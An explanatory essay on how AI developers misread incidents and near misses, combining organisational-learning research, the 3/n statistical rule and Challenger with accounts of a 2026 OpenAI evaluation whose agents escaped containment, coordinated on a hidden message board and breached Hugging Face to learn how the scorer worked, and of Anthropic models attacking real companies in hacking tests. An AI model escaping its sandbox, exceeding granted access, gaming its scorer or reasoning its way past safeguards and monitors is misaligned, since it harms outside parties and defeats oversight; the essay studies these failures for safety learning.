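# How AI developers learn wrong lessons from safety incidents and near misses

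## What counts as an incident, and why few events mislead

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies learn about safety partly from their own failures. When an AI system does something harmful or forbidden, engineers work out why, and the company changes its tests, safeguards or release plans. Airlines and nuclear operators have worked this way for decades. Researchers who study organisations have documented how such learning goes wrong, for instance when people credit a good result to the wrong cause or take a lucky escape as proof that a system is safe.

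AI developers have especially few serious incidents to learn from, and they have often replaced the model involved in one by the time the next occurs. Yet they must decide whether to resume a risky test or start selling a new model before more evidence is available. Governments also have to act on limited evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": early rules may prove ineffective and hard to remove, while late ones leave the public exposed. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, which would provide more evidence but also cause more harm.

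### Incidents and near misses

An incident, in the narrow sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took unauthorised action against real people or systems. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. If an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, deletes a customer's database, that is an incident. If the same command fails only because a password expired that morning, the event is a near miss. Aviation has a similar idea. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) quotes risk analysts who describe near misses as "outcomes that could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune". By that definition, an event that did some harm can also be a near miss for something larger.

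Definitions of an AI "incident" vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for both harmful events and near misses. They also name two earlier stages, a "hazard", which is a flaw in the system, and a "situation", which arises when that flaw meets the outside world. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and still found them inconsistent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts cases of alleged harm and "near harm". The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened.

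An event from 2026 shows how much the wording matters. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was unauthorised action against a real company, so it is an incident in the narrow sense, and the AI Incident Database's wording would easily cover it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report only a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the law's four categories of such incidents in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic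 risk". They judged that last condition the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November. A count of critical safety incidents in California would therefore leave out an event that the state sued over.

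Definitions also leave open what to count as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A court may treat that as one breach, but anyone calculating a failure rate has to decide whether to count it as 1 or 700. They must then divide the total count by the exposure, which is the number of runs, miles or uses in which a failure could have occurred, so even a complete list of incidents isn't enough to calculate a rate.

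### Tests, transcripts and training

Much of the evidence about AI safety comes from model evaluations, in which testers give a model a set of tasks under controlled conditions and score what it does. Each attempt is called a run, and its transcript records what the model read, wrote and did. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work towards an answer or action. It is often investigators' best clue to why a model acted as it did, although it can leave out things that influenced the action.

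Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can also reinforce reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Similar shortcuts turn up in evaluations. Arnold and Llerena cite a case from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which a model asked to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

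Developers run evaluations of hacking ability (cyber evaluations) with some safeguards off. Public AI products have safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter stopped the model halfway through a hacking task, testers would learn that the filter works, but not what the model could do for an attacker who had bypassed it. So they disable the filter and rely on an isolated computing environment to keep the model away from real systems. OpenAI had done this in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it complicates any lesson for ordinary use, because a failure involves a system that no customer has and a clean result doesn't show how well the filters work.

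### Routines, results and targets

How a company uses this evidence depends on how organisations learn in general. The standard account is Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), a review of research in sociology and management. They describe an organisation as a collection of routines, including rules, procedures, technologies and the beliefs that support them. People in organisations more often match a procedure to a situation than calculate the consequences of each choice. Organisations become more likely to use a routine when it coincides with success, and less likely when it coincides with failure. They also search among alternatives and adopt better ones they find.

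In this account, success means meeting a target, and organisations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A developer might routinely run six tests before each release and ship the model if it passes. Every release without a scandal counts as a success and strengthens the routine, whether or not the tests helped prevent one.

This kind of learning can work very well. Levitt and March's clearest case is aircraft production, where the labour cost of the nth airframe fell roughly as Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ, with C₁ the cost of the first airframe and *a* a constant. Factories built many similar airframes, and each one gave prompt, measurable feedback. Safety work at an AI developer offers little such repetition or feedback. If the target is "no serious incident this year", a careless routine with a 5% yearly chance of one and a careful routine with a 1% chance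 will both meet it in about 94 years out of 100, so the results would almost never distinguish them.

Organisations commonly base their targets on a moving average of past performance, which can also mislead them. If the target follows performance closely, whether they meet it is nearly a matter of chance, so they keep or drop routines in response to noise. If the target is very low, almost any routine meets it, and they keep whichever one they happened to adopt early.

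People then disagree about what the results mean. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or on outside forces. Supporters of a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. The routine also stays in place after people forget the history behind it. An engineer who joins after an incident learns that a certain test needs two approvals, but may never hear about the single, ambiguous event that produced the rule.

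Learning in this way leads to several biases. Superstitious learning means becoming confident that an action caused an outcome when the link is weak or accidental. In a competency trap, an organisation keeps using an inferior routine because practice has made it work better than a superior one nobody has tried. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by the risk involved. This makes near misses easy to misread because they are harmless by definition, so people can count them as successes.

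Other biases come from gaps in the record. The hot-stove effect is a lasting bias against options that went badly early on. People avoid those options, so they never collect the evidence that would correct their belief. Undersampling of failure means drawing lessons from a record in which failures are missing more often than successes. Survivorship bias arises when only the cases that passed some filter remain to be studied, as when researchers examine released models and never see the ones that developers withdrew. Thinking more carefully about the surviving cases will not fill these gaps, because the evidence needed is in the missing cases.

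### What a clean record can show

Often the only evidence about a failure is that it has not happened yet. For example, some surgeons reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients had a complication, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

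The derivation is short. Suppose each run of an AI system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this rule for n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, while the exact value is 9.5%.

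Suppose a developer runs a model 150 times and sees no failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3/150, or 2%. If customers use the model 10,000 times a day, the test is compatible with up to 200 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but a model that fails 1% of the time, or 100 times a day, would pass the 150-run test more than one time in five. The developer would need 30,000 runs without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

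We learn little more from a single failure. One failure in 150 runs suggests a rate of about 0.7%, but using the same reasoning to set both a lower and an upper limit gives a range of about 0.03% to 3.1%. At 10,000 uses a day, that is about 3 to 310 failures. People may become far more worried after seeing one failure and relax after seeing none, although the ranges for the two results largely overlap.

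All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. If the 150 runs are ten tasks repeated fifteen times each, and the model behaves almost identically on every repeat, the developer has closer to ten trials than 150. With no failures in ten trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. Failures can be linked too. The agents in the Hugging Face breach left messages for one another, Mission Local reports, so the 700 that joined the attack were far from independent. Levitt and March describe the same problem when organisations pool their experience. If the experiences overlap, people overestimate how much evidence they have, and part of what each organisation hears only repeats what it already believed.

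The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers change the model, its instructions, its tools and its filters, often within weeks. A developer that tests a new version each month with 150 clean runs has 1,800 clean runs after a year, and 3/1,800 is about 0.17%. That limit holds only if all twelve versions have the same failure rate. If the earlier versions are no guide to the latest one, only its own 150 runs count, and the limit is 2%. Most real cases lie in between, because successive versions resemble each other and old results remain partly relevant. Developers have to judge how similar the versions are, because the number of clean runs doesn't show it. Levitt and March warn that frequent changes alter a situation before anyone has understood it, so that the organisation drifts at random when it believes it is improving. They recommend fewer or smaller changes, although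 the organisation then learns less about the alternatives.

### Rare events as numbers and as stories

With so few events, people can either count them or study them closely. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) describes these two views of rare events. In the first, a rare event is a matter of probability, which people usually estimate from how often it occurs. In the second, it is something unusual that people try to make sense of, based on the features that strike them as important.

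The Hugging Face breach is a single event, so it is little help in estimating how often such breaches happen. Studying it in detail, though, can show which safeguard failed, who noticed, and what might have happened if nobody had. Because airlines have very few accidents, the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating unique events as detailed stories rather than single data points. It also points out that learning only from rare events means learning infrequently. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how aviation and nuclear power also look for early signs of accidents among near accidents, because accidents themselves are infrequent, costly and complex.

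One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen, or to expose a missing safeguard, but it is a poor guide to how often the thing will happen again. A story also comes with no equivalent of the 3/n limit to show readers how weak the evidence is. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. An organisation needs a shared account before it can act, but people can agree on an account that is wrong.

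Prior beliefs make a small number of events even more misleading. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (Starbuck, 2009) lists wishful thinking and playing to an audience among the usual reactions, and argues that prior beliefs matter most and that people who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn. One reader of the Hugging Face case can conclude that advanced models are hard to contain, another that OpenAI built a weak test environment, and each can find support in the same few facts. Detail is the best check on this, but little was available at first. In July, Arnold and Llerena observed that the lessons depended on facts not yet public, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment and what instructions and incentives the models had.

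Levitt and March mention a technique that draws on both views. Investigators supplement history with hypothetical histories, which are accounts of events that might have occurred. These give investigators more material and provoke less argument over blame, but they also introduce errors because nobody observed the events. AI developers can reduce that error in a way that airlines cannot. Given a transcript, they can replay an incident by running the model again from a chosen point, with or without changes, and counting how often it goes wrong. A hundred replays give a usable failure rate for that situation, but the developer still has to measure exposure to estimate how often the situation comes up in ordinary use.

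## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: near misses that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. In early July they shut down the affected part of the system, repaired it and restarted the tests. The activity that led to the breach began the next day. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes these events in enough detail to examine how staff interpreted each one, and whether a different interpretation would have led them to stop the tests in time.

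### Six weeks of signals

In May OpenAI was training new research models, and some agents could not finish their tasks because a file was missing or they had no internet access. The agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that OpenAI used to distribute software. In the first request, on 12 May, an agent asked others to upload a missing file. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and others had used login tokens that strangers had left exposed to create files on Hugging Face. By the narrow definition, that unauthorised use of other people's accounts was already an incident, although it is unclear whether any staff knew about it at the time.

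Staff did notice three things before the breach.

| Date | Who saw what | What they made of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not published the team's reading | OpenAI lists no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network, and incident responders investigated | They traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
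| 5 July | After the service crashed, an alert led responders to signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | A security breach of one internal service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials, closed the known flaws and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |

The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it in their own investigation eight days before 5 July.

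On 6 July the rebuilt service blocked three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The agents set up a new message board and got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that Hugging Face runs for its customers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board.

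Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets. On 20 July responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July.

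In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and drew the lesson that security must keep pace with what models can do. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but had since concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks.

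Responders had also taken the narrower view on 5 July, treating the problem as a software flaw that they could fix before carrying on. But if agents attack whatever stands between them and a high score, they will respond to a fix by looking for another flaw. The evaluation contained 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The repairs of 5 and 6 July did not remove any of the 198 from the evaluation.

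### Two readings of a near miss

The alert of 27 June supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the defences were working, since a monitoring tool had spotted the activity, responders had traced it, and nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm. The other is that agents had already got past several controls and nobody knew what would stop them going further. To choose between them, investigators have to ask what prevented the harm. A safeguard that did so by design deserves some credit, but if the agents just hadn't tried the next step, there is no evidence that the defences would hold when they did.

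Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students and NASA personnel to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time, had skipped a review and left a possible design problem uninvestigated. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or had a near miss. In the near-miss version, a fault appeared after launch, and the craft returned its data only because it happened to be at a good angle to the sun. Participants judged the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

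This is outcome bias. An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when an outsider can't see what the decision-maker knew. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave readers all the information available to a physician who chose an operation that kills 8% of patients. Readers still rated the thinking behind the decision more highly if the patient survived.

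Dillon and Tinsley also studied what people do after a near miss. In a second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm, which carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure, was almost certain. Of the participants told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about three-quarters drove on, compared with 13% of those given no such information.

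Both groups, when asked, accepted the stated 40% chance that a storm would wreck the rover, but the people who knew about the earlier storms seem to have found the same odds less worrying. They could reasonably have doubted the figure, because past survival is some evidence that a risk is lower than stated. If the 40% was right, a rover would have only about a 22% chance of surviving three such storms (0.6³). Since this was a simulation with no real rover at stake, the effect may be larger or smaller for an engineer on call at an AI developer.

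The way people describe a near miss can affect whether it makes others less careful or more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments in which participants made choices about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants took fewer precautions when a past near miss seemed like a disaster that did not happen. They became more careful when signs of how close the harm had been made it seem like a disaster that almost happened. A log entry such as "alert investigated, no external impact" encourages people to take fewer precautions. An entry recording that agents had moved through the network, and that nobody had established how far they could go, would encourage more care.

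By late August OpenAI was calling the breach a "warning shot", the second kind of description. The breach had done limited damage, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. It was therefore both an incident for Hugging Face and a near miss for something larger. But OpenAI adopted the more alarming description only after an outside company had been harmed, and the experiments suggest that description would have been more useful on 27 June.

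OpenAI staff had reacted differently to another model that spring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how that model, during internal use, got around restrictions to post its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. It also evaded a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring that followed whole sessions. When it replayed some of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

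So the company could treat a small event as a failure. One plausible reason it didn't do so on 27 June is that the second group of agents were taking a hacking test. Probing the network looks a lot like the assigned task in such a test, although it would be plainly wrong for an office assistant.

OpenAI concluded that the episode with the other model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its policy of releasing models to small groups first and learning from what goes wrong. It published this conclusion on 20 July, the day it discovered its own part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may be right, since limited access did give staff a chance to intervene, but the good outcome is weak evidence for the policy. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, other people had already seen it and used its contents. This did no damage because the contents were a harmless improvement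 to a training method.

### Challenger, counted two ways

NASA's *Challenger* disaster is the standard example of people misreading near misses, and it shows how the same record can support both readings. By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on a very cold morning, rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket failed. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

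Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. From that record, the exact version of the 3/n rule can only show with 95% confidence that the chance of a loss was below about 12% per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so the record could not show which group was right.

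The Rogers Commission (1986) also found that heat had damaged the seals on seven of 24 flights, or 29%. Damage occurred on all four flights with a seal temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. When engineers and managers argued about temperature the night before the launch, they looked at the seven flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the flights without damage are included, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

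The two counts fit together in one equation:

P(loss) = P(damage) × P(loss given damage)

The 24 flights without a loss are evidence about the overall chance of a loss. Seals were damaged on roughly 29% of flights, and the rate was close to 100% in the cold, so the crews' safety depended on damage not leading to a loss. NASA had only seven flights with damage from which to estimate that risk, and no losses in seven gives an upper limit of 35%. Multiplying this limit by the damage rate gives a rough ceiling on the overall chance of a loss of 5% for warm launches (0.15 × 0.35) and 35% for cold ones. This assumes that damage was no more dangerous in the cold, which is optimistic because cold rubber seals a gap more slowly. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later fitted a statistical model to the flight data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic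 seal failure at the launch temperature of 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

Each damaged seal that held was favorable evidence about the second factor. The mistake was to give it more weight than the unfavorable evidence about the first.

At OpenAI, the equivalent of damage is an agent getting past a control, and the equivalent of a loss is serious harm to somebody outside the company. By 5 July, agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, so the first factor was clearly not small. Until then, other companies had been safe mostly because the agents had not yet found a reason to attack one, so the absence of known harm was little evidence of what would happen once they did.

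### Normalised deviance and shrinking margins

NASA kept flying the shuttle despite years of seal damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers and managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each time a flight returned with a sign of danger, they formally acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched again. Each acceptance became the baseline for the next, so they came to treat damage that had at first broken the design rules as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

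Vaughan explained why people inside the process found the danger hard to see. The signals were mixed, because several good flights often followed a bad one. Some were weak, because their meaning was unclear at the time. Others were routine, and came so often that they stopped alarming people.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) described a related process in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*. Engineers build in safety margins because they don't know exactly how much a system can bear. When it keeps working, managers conclude that some of the margin is waste, and cut costs or tighten schedules, then cut further if it still works. They gradually remove the margin that made success likely, and the organisation discovers how much it needed only when something breaks.

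OpenAI ran these evaluations with little safety margin, since the usual safeguards were off and its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover them. But there is no public evidence that it had loosened its precautions because earlier tests went well. The margin shrank mainly because the models improved. NASA did not face quite this problem, since its O-rings did not become more capable between flights. OpenAI noted that earlier models tended to stop when they met a barrier, but the one that posted publicly without permission worked for an hour to get around one. A barrier that held against several generations of models may have held partly because they gave up.

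The OpenAI model that drove the breach had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI later found that probing of off-limits systems rose during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Leaving the May activity alone may therefore have raised the risk directly, as well as making staff more used to it. The O-ring damage that NASA accepted, by contrast, did not make later O-rings more likely to fail.

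### How well the explanation fits

Hindsight is a problem for any account like this one. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events with several possible outcomes. Those who learned how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Readers of this account already know what happened on 11 July, so they may overestimate how likely it seemed at the time of the 27 June alert.

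Claims about the early signals quickly became stronger than those in OpenAI's technical report. In that report, the company wrote that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either, because an earlier response might still have been the wrong one. The response of 5 July, for example, was prompt and fairly thorough but failed within three days.

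Research on disasters has the same weakness. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that close study of catastrophes such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl reveals hazards that people knew about beforehand and failed to act on. That seems true of their cases. But nobody holds a public inquiry into a known hazard that people ignored without harm, so the cases cannot show how often ignoring a known hazard leads to disaster.

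To judge the responders of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms, and OpenAI has not published that number. Suppose staff run 1,000 hacking tests, and in ten of them the agents are heading for somebody else's systems. A monitoring tool flags nine of those ten, but also 10% of the 990 harmless tests, so 99 of its 108 alerts are false alarms. Someone who dismissed every alert would be right 92% of the time and would look experienced and calm.

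Continuing a test after every alert can be a bad policy even if it is usually the right call. In this example, one alert in twelve is serious. If pausing the test would prevent the breach, it is worth pausing for every alert as long as a breach would do more than twelve times as much harm as a pause. That condition is easy to meet when the company could rerun the test a few days later.

The 27 June alert was also more informative than a raw alarm because responders had investigated it. They knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and using a shared service to move through the network. The alert should therefore be compared with other investigated alerts in which agents had plainly gone beyond their setup. There were probably far fewer of those than raw alarms, and many of them may have been serious. Even allowing for hindsight, continuing the tests after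 this alert looks hardest to excuse.

It is unclear whether the on-call staff misread a near miss. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people know about a lucky escape and still count it as a success. The responders may have done the same, or they may have assumed that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, or that another team had approved it. Their reasoning would help answer the question, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders did not examine the question either. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the agents' behaviour, concentrating on 7 to 13 July, but did not cover the earlier training events or OpenAI's investigation process.

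Another explanation is commercial pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, and the executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to release models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story, in which the employees worry that nobody is properly monitoring the newest models during testing. OpenAI responded that it takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese-language summary for DoNews (Yang, 2026). If the account is accurate, the executives had heard about the weakness and put the schedule first. Better descriptions of near misses would do little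 to correct that, because the executives did not mistake a near miss for a success.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these explanations. It compares AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like delay. The second is false assurance from past success, where people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The third is structural secrecy, where the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight.

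Structural secrecy fits the Hugging Face case best. People at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before 5 July, but the leaders who handled the response still missed its importance, which could happen without anyone hiding anything. The *New York Times* story supports production pressure as an explanation, though it relies on emails that the public has not seen in full. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Staff resumed the tests two days after finding a serious compromise, but they had made repairs first, and there is no sign that OpenAI formally redefined the agents' behaviour as acceptable. Vaughan's account covers years of such decisions by much the same people, while the events at OpenAI took six weeks and involved several teams. The OpenAI case looks more like the beginning of normalisation, or simply bad communication, than a fully developed case of normalisation.

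Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof", and accept that the evidence they cite could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so they can show how the mechanisms work but not how often organisations with the same features avoid disaster. They mention the Hugging Face breach only briefly, as evidence that the danger is real, and do not analyse the alerts before it.

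Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test the idea. They argue that successive versions of developers' safety policies should change in response to new safety information if developers are learning, and loosen in response to competition if they are normalising deviance. OpenAI's policies tightened after the breach, which counts as learning by this test. But that is a single observation, made while the company was under intense public scrutiny. A fairer test would look at whether the new rules change after a quiet year and a big release from a rival.

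### What OpenAI changed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws that agents had just used. Its response after 20 July was much broader. The company removed the internal service from the test environment, put untrusted code in more isolated virtual machines, and cut off most routes to the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

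OpenAI also began changing how it trains models, so that they earn credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This addresses the reason for the attacks, which the July repairs did not. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had already worked out how to produce answers when they attacked Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could pass off their cheating as honest work. A sealed test environment would contain agents like these but would not stop them from looking for ways to cheat.

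Several of OpenAI's changes concern how staff handle warning signs. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the team that saw the message board in late May would have had to report it. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond to an incident and who can approve a restart. If these roles had been set earlier, the May and June observations might have reached the people who made the decision on 7 July.

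The most important change shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rules, when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Barkett and colleagues describe the opposite shift at NASA, where people who wanted to delay a launch ended up having to prove that it was unsafe.

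OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. The requirement covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the breach is no longer an independent test, because investigators had used what they learned from it to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The 27 June alert also came two weeks before the break-in, so a lack of warning time was not the main problem in the summer.

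Whether the 30-minute rule lasts will depend heavily on how many alerts are false alarms, a number OpenAI has not published. If most urgent alerts turn out to be harmless, staff will become practiced at clearing them within half an hour, and managers will see each cleared alert as a test that didn't have to stop. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept damaged seals even though they followed a formal procedure for reviewing each one.

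## Anthropic's three intrusions: first conclusions and what replays showed

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for similar events in its own hacking tests. Anthropic began searching stored transcripts on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July.

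In each case Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations.

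Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked that company in four runs. In the worst of them, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The newest model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost contact with its assigned target, mistook strangers' machines for part of the exercise and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

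### From operational failure to misaligned models

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic reasoned that the models were told to hack and falsely assured that nothing around them was real, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the companies they attacked were simulated. On that view, the main remedies are better containment and clearer instructions.

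Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 had suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest model had stopped by itself. The company called this pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. At the end of the post, though, it listed the newest model's decision to stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism" without repeating the warning.

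A month later, Anthropic had changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the misleading set-up had contributed, and it had not yet settled whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and knowingly ignored the signs.

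On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment. It now wrote that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. It withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them "solely on what Claude said it believed". As in July, Anthropic identified the configuration mistake as the immediate cause and found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it was doing.

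Much of the evidence for the harsher reading was already public in July. Anthropic reported then that Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had later decided that the internet it was using was fake. The reading changed mainly because the investigators put less trust in the model's own explanation. That explanation also appeared to sway one of the company's automated monitors. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the same transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with Mythos 5's written reasoning included and about 50% with the reasoning removed.

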